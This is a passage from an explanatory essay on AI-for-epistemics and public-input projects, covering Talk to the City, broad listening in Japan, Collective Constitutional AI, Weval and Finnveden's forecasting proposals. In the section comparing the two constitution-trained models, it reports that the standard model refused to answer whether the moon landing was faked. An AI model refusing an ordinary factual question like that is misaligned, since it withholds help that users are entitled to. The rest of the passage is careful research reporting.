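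### Who would judge

Certification bodies would test systems against the standard before release, and adjudication bodies would use it to rule on particular statements challenged afterwards. Industry or government could set up these bodies. The developer or whoever instructed the system would face penalties that rise steeply with the severity of the falsehood.

The obvious objection is that political groups would want to control a body with the power to decide what is true. A government or movement that did so could have AI systems repeat propaganda and penalise them for contradicting it. Even without such control, an early ruling could become dogma. Evans and colleagues raise both risks themselves. They would aim the rules at egregious falsehoods, exempt human speech, let AI systems argue for unorthodox views, publish the reasoning behind at least some rulings and keep many of them provisional.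 Their possible models include courts, Wikipedia and prediction markets.

These safeguards would be better at limiting the damage from honest mistakes than at stopping someone determined to capture an evaluation body. Much depends on judging how confident a statement may be, and a captured body could be strict with its opponents and lenient with its friends. Spreading the work among several competing bodies would help, but developers could then seek out a lenient one. The risk of capture must be weighed against the alternative, in which a few AI companies settle the same questions privately for their own products.

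No certification or adjudication body of this kind appears to exist as of late 2026. Researchers do measure how often models state falsehoods, and Forethought has since proposed benchmarks of epistemic virtue, but a low score can only hurt a developer's reputation and sales. The closest official measure is probably a US executive order of July 2025, which told federal agencies to buy only language models that met principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The order created no independent evaluator, and it singled out diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts AI output.

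## The AI Objectives Institute and tools for collective agency

The certification bodies that Evans and colleagues proposed could end up serving whoever controlled them. The AI Objectives Institute, a nonprofit research lab, began with a broader worry that markets, companies and governments already pursue goals that leave out much of what people care about, and that powerful AI could make them better at pursuing those goals.

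Peter Eckersley, a former chief computer scientist at the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, co-founded the institute in 2021. He died in September 2022, and the entrepreneur Deger Turan took over. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, wrote in a notice titled *AI Objectives Institute looks to course correct AI development* (2023) that the institute wanted to steer AI's objectives without restraining its progress. Its white paper, *A Research Agenda for the Production of a Flourishing Civilization*, came out in February 2023.

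### Markets with something missing

When a steel mill dumps waste into a river, the price of its steel covers ore, fuel and wages but not the damage to the river. Competition therefore favours cheap steel and dirty water, even if nobody involved wants a dirty river. An AI system trained to maximise a score can go wrong in a similar way, by sacrificing whatever the score leaves out. Explaining the institute's thinking in an online discussion, Eckersley described some bad market outcomes as missing components of an objective function, the quantity a system tries to maximise. He wanted to work out whether and how to add the missing incentives, not to dismantle markets.

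Adding them can backfire. If the government taxes one pollutant, the mill may switch to another that inspectors don't measure. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Eckersley considered such failures deeply analogous to failures of AI safety. He also thought that left and right disagree about economic policy partly because they differ on how often they expect markets and regulators to fail. The institute meant to reduce both kinds of failure.

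A commenter in the same discussion objected that a market is just people trading for their own reasons, with no source code in which anyone could set an objective. On this view, bad outcomes arise when each person's best move leaves everyone worse off. The objection seems right, and it weakens the analogy, since an engineer can change an AI system's objective. It also weakens the institute's remedy, because a mill owner who learns exactly how the neighbours feel about the river still saves money by dumping waste in it.

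The AI Objectives Institute uses the term "collective agency" without formally defining it, but it means roughly a group's ability to work out what its members want and get it done. In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) argue that humanity will keep its agency only if its most powerful systems act on its will, and they call governments, firms and NGOs the most powerful systems today. The institute's tools mostly address the part of this problem that better information can solve.

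*How Can AI Be Used to Inform Policymaking?* (Turan and McKenzie, 2024) describes a trade-off in existing methods of finding out what people want. Opinion polls reach many people but ask them narrow questions, while focus groups get detailed answers from a few. In Ashby's terms, a yes-or-no referendum takes at most one bit from each voter. A language model can read thousands of answers in people's own words far faster than human analysts can. *Introducing the AI Objectives Institute's Research* presents the institute's choice of projects as differential technological development.

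### How Talk to the City works

The institute's main tool, Talk to the City, takes in survey answers, social media posts or interview transcripts and produces a report that readers can explore. Turan and McKenzie describe four steps:

1. A language model reads all the text and lists the topics and subtopics.
2. The model goes through each person's contribution, extracts the main claims, and files each one under a subtopic with the original words attached.
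3. The model compares the claims within each subtopic and merges those that mean the same thing, keeping every quotation.
4. Ordinary software sorts the topics by the number of claims and builds a web page with charts.

Suppose a city asks how to improve its buses and gets five replies.

| Comment | Claims extracted | Topic |
|---|---|---|
| "The last bus leaves at nine, so I can't take late shifts at the hospital." | Buses should run later | Evening service |
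| "Fares are too high. And run the buses later." | Fares are too high | Fares |
| | Buses should run later | Evening service |
| "Later buses, please." | Buses should run later | Evening service |
| "My mother can't board at the clinic because there's no ramp." | The clinic stop needs a ramp | Accessibility |
| "No more evening buses. They wake my children." | There should be no more evening buses | Evening service |

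The five comments contain six claims. Merging the three requests for later buses leaves four distinct claims, and a reader who clicks on the merged claim sees all three quotations. Evening service comes first in the report because it has the most claims.

Another version produces a map. Software converts each extracted argument into numbers, with similar arguments getting similar numbers, and plots it as a point. Clustering programs then find dense patches of points. *Talk to the City*, a set of notes on the tool, lists these programs as BERTopic, HDBSCAN and UMAP. A lone opinion is a problem for this approach because it sits far from any dense patch.

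### Where the errors enter

Extraction separates a wish from the reasons for it. The hospital worker's comment becomes the same claim as "Later buses, please", and only the quotation still mentions the late shifts. Splitting a comment badly can also change its meaning. A model might extract "Fares should go up" from "I'd pay more if the buses ran later", though that person never asked for higher fares.

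Merging two claims goes wrong when they share a subject but differ in substance. At workshops in Taiwan, some participants wondered whether smart wheelchairs would reduce patients' trips to hospital, and others whether technology would reduce the number of people accompanying patients. In one version of the report, the model combined these into a claim that caregivers might visit the hospital less often. Turan and McKenzie found this sort of conflation a bigger problem than invented claims, and harder to avoid when they asked for a shorter report.

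Sorting by volume puts the missing ramp near the bottom, even though one passenger can't use the bus without a ramp. The volume also depends on who took part and how much they talked. The AI Objectives Institute lists secure preference counts, such as voting with verified identities, as outside the tool's scope, so the longest topic can't be taken as the public's first priority. Turan and McKenzie also warn that models trained to avoid giving offence may misrepresent opinions that many people find offensive.

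A model could also invent a claim, such as that residents want free travel for nurses. The links to quotations help readers catch invented claims and bad merges by letting them check each claim against what people wrote. They don't help readers find comments the model skipped, because no claim in the report links to those comments.

### The one test with numbers

The best evidence on Talk to the City's accuracy comes from Heal Michigan, a project with Silent Cry, a nonprofit that serves people who have been in prison and their families. In summer 2023 the team interviewed 12 people on video, for about eight hours in total, and the tool extracted 529 claims. Each participant then checked the claims taken from their own interview.

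They flagged 26 of the 529 claims, or 4.9%. They called seven inaccurate and four misfiled, and asked for the removal of another fifteen, some of them duplicates. The inaccurate and misfiled claims together make up about 2% of the total. Turan and McKenzie found no invented claims.

This is a good result for a 2023 model, but the sample is small and the tool's makers ran the test. Six of the twelve participants flagged nothing, which could mean that the summaries had no errors or that the participants read them quickly. More seriously, the participants were checking what the report contained, so the error rate doesn't cover what it left out. One woman had described leaving prison, failing to find housing and moving into an abandoned house, which she repaired over the years until the owner signed it over to her. No version of the report included her story among the quotations on access to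 housing. To test for omissions, people would need to read the transcripts first and list what mattered, ideally with a human analyst's report for comparison.

### Taiwan and other early users

A larger trial took place in Taiwan in late 2023, when the Taiwan AI Academy led five workshops on AI with more than 400 participants. The organisers used Talk to the City and other tools to summarise over 2,000 opinions. The resulting report identified themes that ran across the workshops, such as AI's effects on society and culture, which an analyst working from the official topics might have missed. It was also long, and reached the limit of ten subtopics per topic. Several users told the interviewers that Talk to the City gave them more context than Polis, an older tool in which people vote on one another's statements.

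Turan and McKenzie conclude that the tool ensured a broader range of voices was heard. But it analysed discussions among people the organisers had already brought together, so it can only have affected whose remarks reached the report's readers. Turan and McKenzie don't identify a policy that changed as a result.

*Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) describes another project, Recursive Public, in which a language model summarised public discussions about AI and Talk to the City mapped the arguments. The participants listed priorities, then discussed one in depth and wrote policy guidelines for it.

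The tool did worse when people had little to say. The Mina Foundation, which governs a blockchain project, tested it on proposals for its own governance. Fewer than half of the members responded, and many of those voted without giving reasons, so the report was sparse. The foundation needed fuller responses more than it needed help summarising them. In response, the institute worked on a chatbot that would ask participants follow-up questions.

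### Broad listening in Japan

The tool's largest following is in Japan, where people call the practice "broad listening", the reverse of broadcasting. Takahiro Anno, an engineer and novelist, ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024 as an independent. In his announcement that June, *Takahiro Yasuno to run for Governor of Tokyo* (2024; the English title misreads his surname), he promised to use the election period to listen to voters as well as speak to them.

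The campaign used Talk to the City to analyse opinions. Hirokazu Nishio, a software researcher who wrote about its use in the campaign, keeps an index of the published reports and the campaign's code. An AI avatar of Anno answered questions on YouTube, and voters without a computer could telephone a version with his voice. The manifesto was on GitHub, a site where programmers share and revise code, and anyone could propose an edit.

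The campaign accepted dozens of those edits, so the public changed the manifesto. But the edits came through GitHub, from people comfortable using it, so they are little evidence of what Talk to the City contributed. Its map of opinions may have influenced the candidate's thinking, but that is much harder to trace than an accepted edit. Anno won about 155,000 votes and came fifth.

The winner, Yuriko Koike, had her government take up the idea within months of the election. Anno became an adviser to GovTech Tokyo, which supports the city's digital services, and the government asked residents for their views on Tokyo in the 2050s. *Shin Tokyo 2050 Broad Listening*, a collection of records from that project, includes steps for extracting opinions with Talk to the City. Nobody appears to have shown which parts of the government's long-term plan would have been different without the method.

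In 2025 Anno helped start Digital Democracy 2030, a project that released an open-source tool called Kouchou AI. The tool builds on Talk to the City and groups comments in much the same way. He also founded a party, Team Mirai, and won a seat in the upper house that July. The party let people discuss its manifesto with a chatbot, which turned their suggestions into proposed edits. This goes further than a Talk to the City report because the party has to accept or reject each one. By the time Team Mirai won eleven seats in the lower house in February 2026, other parties had also tried broad listening.

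Those seats aren't evidence that the summaries were accurate, since voters had many other reasons to like a new party run by engineers. The Japanese case is better evidence of how readily others can adopt the institute's tools. The institute had published its code, so a campaign could adapt it in weeks without waiting for the institute to grow. Anno and Nishio supplied much of what Engelbart would have called methodology by showing when to ask for opinions and what to do with the answers.

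### The other projects and the institute in 2026

None of the institute's other projects has had comparable success.

| Project | Purpose | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moral Mirror | help people reflect on themselves through AI-assisted journaling | a proof-of-concept prototype |
| Lucid Lens | show people the source of online content and the intent behind it | no known product in use |
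| AI Supply Chain Observatory | give early warning of supply disruptions and find their causes | no known users |
| Open Agency Architecture | let institutions use very capable AI in separate modules under human oversight | no known adopter |
| Transformative Simulations Research | rehearse responses to powerful AI through war games and simulations | research, with no known tool |
| Markets as Learning Optimizers | compare optimisation in AI and in social systems | research, with no known tool |

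Funding probably partly explains why the institute concentrated on one tool. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Objectives Institute* (2023) records a $500,000 grant that covered only Talk to the City and Moral Mirror. The funder, a sister organisation of the Future of Life Foundation, later supported the AI Objectives Institute's work with labour unions, again through Talk to the City, under *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI*. Unions suit the tool fairly well because their members share a purpose and their leaders can act on what they learn.

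Turan left in 2024 to run the forecasting platform Metaculus, and Colleen McKenzie became executive director. The AI Objectives Institute still hosts a public version of Talk to the City. On its home page, it describes its work as "decoding and realigning the incentives that determine AI futures", which is close to Eckersley's original concern. It also advertises there for both economists and engineers. The institute looks active but small. Reletter's directory entry for *AOI's Newsletter* lists an issue from February 2026, and the previous one came out in June 2025.

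## The Collective Intelligence Project and public input into AI

The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit whose founders include Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, wants the public to make some of the decisions about AI, or at least to have real influence over them. A Talk to the City report, by contrast, summarises what people said and leaves someone else to act on it. In its founding white paper, the project describes collective intelligence as how a society sets its priorities and acts on them, which covers markets, elections and courts as well as software.

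### Progress, participation and safety

The white paper argues that the people who govern powerful technologies tend to assume they must give up one of three goals: technical progress, public participation or safety. It calls this the transformative technology trilemma.

| What gives way | The white paper's name | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | capitalist acceleration | start-ups racing to build AI or edit genes | risks spread without public oversight |
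| Participation | authoritarian technocracy | China's response to Covid | people lose rights, and planners lack information |
| Progress | shared stagnation | calls to halt investment in new technology | too little nuclear power, public health and medicine |

These examples illustrate the trilemma but don't show that anyone can escape it. Consulting the public takes time, for instance, and a company that waits for the result may fall behind one that doesn't. The white paper accepts that some trade-offs will remain and argues that people should make them using good information about the consequences and about what the public wants. This claim is more modest than saying the trilemma can be escaped, and easier to believe.

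The project planned to work on "value elicitation", which means finding out what groups of people want and combining their answers. It also planned to build institutions that would act on those answers, starting with a "CI Corporation", a company whose investors could earn only a limited return.

Unlike most of the other agendas, the Collective Intelligence Project's aims to produce a legitimate group decision, one that people have reason to accept even if they would have chosen something else. A tool that rates pundits, by contrast, succeeds if its users end up with fewer false beliefs. Nobody has ground truth for whether a chatbot should put free speech ahead of avoiding offence, so it matters a great deal who took part, who wrote the questions and whether anyone has to act on the answer.

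### How an alignment assembly works

In 2023 the project began running "alignment assemblies", which ask a defined group of people a question about AI on behalf of an organisation that has a decision to make. The details vary, but an assembly that uses Polis goes roughly like this:

1. The project and its partner agree on a core question. The partner promises to take the answer into account.
2. The organisers decide whose views they need and recruit a sample of those people.
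3. Participants read some instructions and vote on short statements, choosing "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can also add statements for others to vote on.
4. Moderators remove duplicates and nonsense. Software then sorts the participants into groups that voted alike and ranks the statements.
5. The organisers turn the results into something the partner can use, such as a list of risks or a set of rules.
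6. The partner decides what to do.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* lists four pilots with partners from that period:

| Partner | Question | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Which risks of language models does the US public want measured and reduced? | inform tests of models and the criteria for releasing them |
| Anthropic | What principles should an AI system follow? | train a model on the answers |
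| Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs | How should government policy respond to generative AI? | shape an "Ideathon" and later policy |
| Creative Commons | How should the foundation respond when AI companies train on work under its licences? | guide the foundation's response |

### Counting opinion groups as well as people

A simple vote count lets a large group outvote a small one every time. Polis can instead rank statements by bridging, which favours statements approved by people who usually disagree with each other. The Community Notes algorithm on the social network X applies the same idea to corrections of posts.

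The software first places each participant on a two-dimensional map according to their votes, and then divides the map into clusters. Each cluster is an opinion group. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, by the nonprofit behind Polis, explains how to score a statement from there. For each group, estimate the chance that a random member agrees:

(1 + agreements) / (2 + votes)

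The score is the product of these estimates across all groups. The added 1 and 2 make the estimate one half when nobody in a group has voted, and keep a few early votes from producing an extreme score.

Suppose there are two groups of 100 people and everybody votes.

| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Total agreeing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divisive | 80 | 20 | 100 | 81/102 × 21/102 ≈ 0.16 |
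| Shared | 55 | 55 | 110 | 56/102 × 56/102 ≈ 0.30 |
| Popular but divisive | 95 | 20 | 115 | 96/102 × 21/102 ≈ 0.19 |

The shared statement has only ten more supporters than the divisive one but scores nearly twice as high. It also scores higher than the third statement, which has the most supporters.

The result depends heavily on how the software groups people. If it had treated all 200 people as one group, the popular but divisive statement would have scored 116/202, or 0.57, and the shared one 111/202, or 0.55, so the order would have flipped. Groups also count equally whatever their size, so each member of a small group has more influence. A minority gets this protection only if its members vote alike often enough for the software to group them together.

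### The constitution that the public wrote

The most ambitious assembly was with Anthropic. The company already used Constitutional AI, a method in which developers write principles and a model uses them to choose between possible responses. Those choices then help train the model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes what happened when members of the public supplied the principles.

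The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. They started the vote with 21 statements of their own, and participants had to vote on 30 before adding any. Altogether the participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. (Huang and colleagues give an average of 34, which is the number of votes per statement.)

Turning this into a constitution took a lot of human judgement. After moderation, 275 statements remained. The moderators rejected "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because changing the constitution wouldn't enable the model to do that. The software found two opinion groups. Anthropic's existing constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95, which set the cut-off score at 0.723. They merged similar statements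 and reworded the results as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Anthropic (2023) reported that the final constitution had 75 principles.

About half of the concepts in the public's principles also appeared in Anthropic's version. The public's principles put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and they described good behaviour more often than bad behaviour.

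The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions.

| Test | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |
| Social bias | lower on all nine dimensions | higher on all nine |

The ratings are Elo scores. With a gap of 22 points, the higher-rated model wins about 53 comparisons in 100, so people slightly preferred the standard model on harmlessness. This interpretation follows the paper's text, but its results table labels the same row "harmfulness".

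The two models also behaved differently in ways that fit their constitutions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why scientists consider it real, while the standard model refused to answer. The public model declined more often to give opinions on political questions, which probably explains why its answers matched every political group's slightly less closely than the standard model's did.

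The bias result is encouraging, but the researchers trained only one model on each constitution, so some of the differences could be due to chance. They also didn't directly measure whether either model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had still not investigated how far such a model follows a specific principle. The participants' broad agreement also calls for some caution, because agreeing that an AI system should be unbiased is much easier than agreeing on what an unbiased answer about abortion looks like. Scoring by consensus also drops the statements that divide the groups most sharply, so it can't settle the hardest disputes.

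### What Anthropic did next

Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* reports that Claude 3, released in March 2024, kept most of the principles the company had published in May 2023 and added one informed by the public process. The new principle tells Claude to be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them. Anthropic said the addition reduced stereotype bias.

This is a change to a widely used product, and Anthropic attributes it to the assembly. But it is one principle out of 75, and Anthropic chose which part of the public's constitution to use. In January 2026 the company replaced its list of principles with a much longer document in which it explains its reasoning to the model, so the experiment is now mostly of historical interest.

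### Global Dialogues

The assemblies were single events, but Global Dialogues, which the project launched in February 2025, repeats the exercise about every two months with people from around the world. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues*, participants come through Prolific, a company that recruits people for paid studies, and spend 15 to 60 minutes on Remesh, a platform for group discussion. The project repeats some questions to track change over time, and outside organisations can add their own.

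*More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that the fourth round had 1,052 participants in 68 countries. That averages about 15 people per country, far too few to show what people in any one country think.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* summarises the 2025 rounds using three indices of how people use AI, how much they trust it and what they expect from it. About 67% used AI for emotional support at least once a month. About 55% trusted chatbots, but only about 34% trusted the companies that make them.

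The project has been a bit careless with these figures. The summary says 58% trusted chatbots more than their elected representatives, and 37% thought AI could make better decisions for them than those representatives. *Democracy and AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project's review of the same year, gives 58% for the question about better decisions. The review also counts six dialogues with over 10,000 people, while the summary counts seven with more than 6,000. The summary's count fits better with rounds of about 1,000 people. Anyone planning to base a policy on this work would do better to check the published data.

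### Weval and the move into testing

Engineers can't tell from a survey result what to change in a model, so the Collective Intelligence Project offers Weval, a free platform where doctors, teachers or community groups can write questions for AI models and criteria for marking the answers. According to the project's *Notes on building collective intelligence into evals*, Weval combines the results of these tests into leaderboards.

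Before Sri Lanka's 2025 local elections, the project and local organisations tested models on practical questions a voter might ask. Most models gave generic, irrelevant answers, often even when the question included local context. This kind of test needs writers who know how Sri Lankan elections work, but it doesn't need a representative sample.

For another test, the project asked about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives what political bias in an AI system looks like. The participants produced 400 prompts and 107 marking criteria, and the project reports more than 70% agreement across the political groups. This is a step toward the kind of shared standard that the 2025 executive order on "ideological neutrality" would need.

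The Collective Intelligence Project runs a related programme in India, Samiksha, with Microsoft Research and Karya, an organisation that pays people across India for data work. Samiksha covers health, farming, education and law, and has gathered more than 25,000 queries in 11 languages and over 100,000 human evaluations.

The project also uses the dialogues to test "digital twins", which are models that imitate how a group of people would answer. Zarinah Agnew, its research director, describes the participants' real answers as ground truth for these tests. A model that misrepresents a community would predict that community's answers poorly. But if the people in the sample are unusual, a twin could score well by copying their peculiarities. If the twins are good, companies might also be tempted to consult them instead of real people.

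For 2026, the Collective Intelligence Project planned tests of whether models are truthful and impartial and reason in good faith, as well as tests of legal and farming advice in India with Anthropic and Karya. It also announced in *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* that it had joined a Stanford-led forum to gather public views on how much freedom AI agents should have.

### Which decisions changed

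In its review of 2025, the project says that Meta, the AI company Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes used the dialogues to test their assumptions and shape their plans for evaluating AI. It also says that Weval influenced how developers tuned and released models, and gave the governments of India, Taiwan and Sri Lanka independent assessments for oversight and purchasing. The project is the only source for these claims, which include no example of a release, rule or purchase that would have been different without its work. Claude 3's disability principle is still the clearest case of a developer confirming a change.

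Taiwan may be the best example among governments. In March 2024 its digital ministry held an online assembly of several hundred citizens on fraud and false information, and in July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law requiring online platforms to verify advertisers. The ministry had worked with the project on assemblies the year before, but the 2024 assembly used Stanford's deliberation software, and voters were already angry about scam advertisements. It's hard to say how much of the law is due to the assembly, let alone to the project.

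### Who counts as the public

Dai (2026), in *Who is the public?*, questions whether paid study participants can represent everyone else. Typical academic studies on Prolific pay up to $10 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 US states, and it is unclear how that affects who signs up. Dai still thinks polls are useful for rough judgements of the public mood. Global Dialogues also recruits through Prolific, so the concern applies to it too. People who do paid tasks online are probably more comfortable with technology than other people, which could inflate the figures on trust in chatbots.

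The constitution experiment had a similar problem. The researchers screened out people who hadn't heard of generative AI, and argued that this wouldn't distort the sample much because 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But the other 42% would also have been affected by the resulting chatbots.

Huang and colleagues reply that pilots without the screening produced poor data, and they recommend more teaching beforehand in places where people have little experience of AI. They don't claim that their participants represent the whole US public. The Collective Intelligence Project told a reader that it balances the sample for the dialogues across population groups. That corrects the proportions by age and region, for example, but doesn't correct for differences between people who join survey panels and people who don't.

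*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that a collective constitution is a kind of majority rule, which is only partly right. With two groups, a statement needed agreement from roughly 72% or more of each group to reach the 0.723 cut-off, a much stricter test than a majority. The objection is stronger for minorities that the software never identified as groups.

### Consultation without power

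A company can gain publicity from holding an assembly without acting on its recommendations. One reader commented on the project's 2025 review that the organisers control the topics and format, and that there is little way to turn the discussion into collective action. OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* acknowledges that turning public input into outcomes is a considerable challenge.

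The project's main response is to seek "committed audiences", partners that promise in advance to take the results into account. This is better than sending out a report without a specific recipient, but a partner can consider the results and still reject them. A stronger promise would be to adopt the results or publish reasons for each departure from them. Weval offers another kind of pressure because outsiders can use it to test a model without the developer's permission, and a government could refuse to buy a model that does badly.

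The white paper had already said that understanding collective values isn't enough and that institutions must be able to act on them. The CI Corporation was meant to do this. The project hoped to see several new kinds of organisation running within 18 months. In August 2026, the projects listed on the Collective Intelligence Project's website included Weval, the dialogues and a platform on which communities can shape models with their own constitutions, but no such corporation. The public still has no formal vote in any of the companies whose models the project tests.

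## Lukas Finnveden's project lists of 2024

Lukas Finnveden's two Forethought posts from 2024, the January list in *Project ideas* and the August essay *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?*, address whether the people making decisions about AI will understand what they are deciding. The Collective Intelligence Project has a different aim, which is to give more people a say in those decisions.

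### Three groups of projects

One group of projects in the January list applies differential technological development to AI by speeding up the abilities that help people answer important questions. Finnveden names forecasting, philosophy and the detection of dishonest persuasion as subjects where it would help to have good advice early. Some entries are small tools, such as a program that searches a person's stated views for contradictions. Finnveden warns that a user who firmly believes one conspiracy theory may need to adopt several more to make their views consistent.

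Another group of projects would get people to use good AI advice and trust it as much as it deserves. The most concrete proposal is a research organisation modelled on the charity evaluator GiveWell, which many people trust because it publishes its reasoning in enough detail for outsiders to check. Using the best available AI, the new organisation could do the same kind of research on a much wider range of topics. But if it published a thousand reviews a year, outsiders could check only a few, so it would matter a lot which ones they chose.

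Finnveden also proposes a non-partisan government agency that would use leading AI models to advise on policy. He models it on the Congressional Budget Office, which the US Congress set up in the 1970s partly to rely less on the White House for budget information. He cites a survey in which more than 30 economists agreed, and none disagreed, that the office had issued credible forecasts for both parties' proposals. An AI agency could make the government less dependent on advisers built by AI companies, and the legislature less dependent on those built by the executive. But some of its advice would be harder to check than the office's estimates. Later budgets show roughly how far off many of those estimates were, but nobody can observe what would have happened under a treaty the government rejected.

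The remaining group is laws against bad persuasion, though Finnveden wasn't sure what they should contain. One idea is to regulate AI that campaigns pay for to talk to voters in real time. The law could require it to cite a source for every claim, or to take the same positions with every voter. He thinks it's plausibly good if this makes engaging campaign chatbots hard to build. Another idea is to ban companies from paying to change what someone else's chatbot says. In his example, Walmart couldn't pay OpenAI to make ChatGPT more positive about Walmart, but it could build its own chatbot on OpenAI's models to promote its shops.

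Officials could enforce most of this by comparing transcripts and reading contracts, without ruling on what is true. That avoids the main danger of the truth-judging bodies that Evans and colleagues proposed. But a campaign could still give every voter the same misleading message and cite sources for it.

### Why start early

Better AI will make many of these projects easier, which is a reason to wait. Finnveden's main reason for starting now is that good advice would help with upcoming decisions. He also describes three ways early choices could have lasting effects.

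Bad judgement can persist because people whose beliefs have gone badly wrong may no longer be able to recognise a better method of forming them. AI could make this worse if people ask their personal assistants to shield them from views they find repugnant, some of which may be correct. Communities could also press their members to use such filters. Finnveden worries most about ethics and other subjects with few objective standards, where somebody who has reasoned badly for years may sincerely approve of the result.

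Reputation takes a long time to build, so an institution that people should trust in ten years may need to start its track record now. Arriving early may also give it a semi-permanent advantage over later competitors. A bad tool that arrives first would benefit in the same way, which can lead to trust lock-in, where people keep relying on an established tool that doesn't deserve their trust.

The third way involves what Finnveden calls a veil of ignorance. On many controversial questions, nobody yet knows which side AI-based methods will support. Two parties that disagree about immigration might therefore agree today to give weight to a method, since each expects to be right. Once the method gives an answer, the losing side has a reason to call the method unreliable. The same reasoning supports setting up the advisory agency before anyone knows its conclusions.

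People can probably predict better than in 2024 which side an AI's answers will favor. They have asked chatbots about nearly every political dispute, and the US order of July 2025 on "ideological neutrality" treated some of the answers as partisan. An agreement is still possible for newer questions, or for methods that work very differently from today's chatbots.

### Which abilities should come first

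In the August essay, Finnveden says more precisely which abilities he wants AI to gain, and relative to what. He draws three contrasts.

Finnveden wants AI to be much better at persuading people of true things than of false ones. Suppose a system argues for true and false claims equally often, and convinces 60% of listeners when the claim is true and 55% when it is false. Then 52% of the people it convinces would believe something true. If it convinced only 10% of listeners when the claim is false, that share would rise to 86%. He cites a test in which the models of the time seemed significantly better at persuading people of true things.

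He also wants AI's ability to understand the world to improve relative to its ability to build new technology. Understanding includes forecasting, policy development, geopolitical strategy and philosophy, while building includes coding, biological research and robotics. Building usually gives faster feedback, allows more precise mathematical models, splits more easily into specialised parts and involves less politics. He suspects, but isn't confident, that putting understanding first would reduce accidents and misuse. The division isn't perfect, since better geopolitical strategy also helps an aggressor.

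Faster feedback makes building easier to automate, so the default order may be the opposite of the one Finnveden wants. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI for epistemics the good the bad and the ugly* thinks this is already happening, with AI speeding up mathematics, coding and the manipulation of people but not helping much with philosophy or long-range strategy.

The last contrast is between what an AI system can do for its developers and what it can do for goals of its own. Finnveden imagines a model trained to predict the stock market. It might develop powerful methods and interesting hypotheses, but its developers would only see the predicted prices. He wants to narrow this gap by getting more out of models' existing abilities. He acknowledges that this could also speed up AI research, and recommends avoiding coding and working on neglected uses such as forecasting.

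### Two filters for choosing projects

Finnveden expected that many projects that improve AI's reasoning in the short run wouldn't matter after a couple of years, so he suggested two filters.

- **Avoid what more compute will solve anyway.** This comes from the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that general methods that use more computation tend to beat methods that build in human knowledge. A hand-written sequence of forecasting steps is a poor investment if a later model can choose its own steps. A way to produce large amounts of training data becomes more useful as compute gets cheaper.
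- **Avoid what industry will do better.** AI companies already have huge incentives to build agents that can work for longer and navigate ordinary software. A small group is unlikely to add much.

Ought's work on medical trials illustrates the first problem, since newer models can handle a long document without most of Ought's special machinery. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026) extends this reasoning. Once AI can do much of the research and development, building a tool takes little effort, but making it excellent is hard without a way to judge its quality. This suggests putting fewer resources into the tools themselves and more into ways to test them.

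A project that fails a filter can still be useful if its purpose is indirect. Direct strategies are meant to improve AI's abilities or the rules around it. Indirect strategies use demonstrations, tests and arguments to show that AI will soon be very good at this kind of work, so that governments and AI companies start preparing. A demonstration can achieve this even if, two years later, its methods are obsolete and a large company has overtaken the group that made it.

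Finnveden was only somewhat enthusiastic about indirect strategies. Officials may judge AI by how clever it seems in general and ignore forecasting scores. Forecasting with explicit probabilities has also never become popular among human professionals. He guessed that it isn't useful enough for outsiders to displace people with experience in a field, and that professions change their habits slowly. He expected AI forecasters to gain acceptance more easily, because people already measure AI with numbers and will have other reasons to use it.

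Finnveden doesn't apply the industry filter strictly. His August list includes scalable oversight, though he notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had teams working on it. Outsiders could have more to add on controversial political topics, where the January list recommends testing these methods.

### Forecasting as a training ground

Most of the August list is about forecasting. Accurate forecasts would be useful in themselves, especially forecasts of what each available decision would lead to. They would also show which habits of reasoning are worth applying to questions without ground truth.

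Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question it is

(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

Telling a good forecaster from a slightly worse one takes many questions. Suppose each event has a 70% chance of happening. A forecaster who always answers 70% will have an average Brier score of 0.21, and one who always answers 60% will average 0.22, where lower is better. Individual scores vary so much by luck that it takes about 340 independent questions before the expected gap is twice its standard error. Comparing dozens of reasoning strategies would take thousands of questions, which is why Finnveden wants AI to write the questions and look up the answers.

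He expects the method to depend on how far ahead the forecast looks:

| Forecast range | Source of feedback | What the AI would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Short, such as tomorrow's news | AI systems write questions, forecast the answers and check them the next day | instincts that may be hard to put into words |
| Medium, 1 to 12 months | a smaller supply of questions with known outcomes, again mostly written by AI | which reasoning strategies tend to work |
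| Long, more than a year | people, or AI systems imitating people | to apply lessons from medium-range forecasting |

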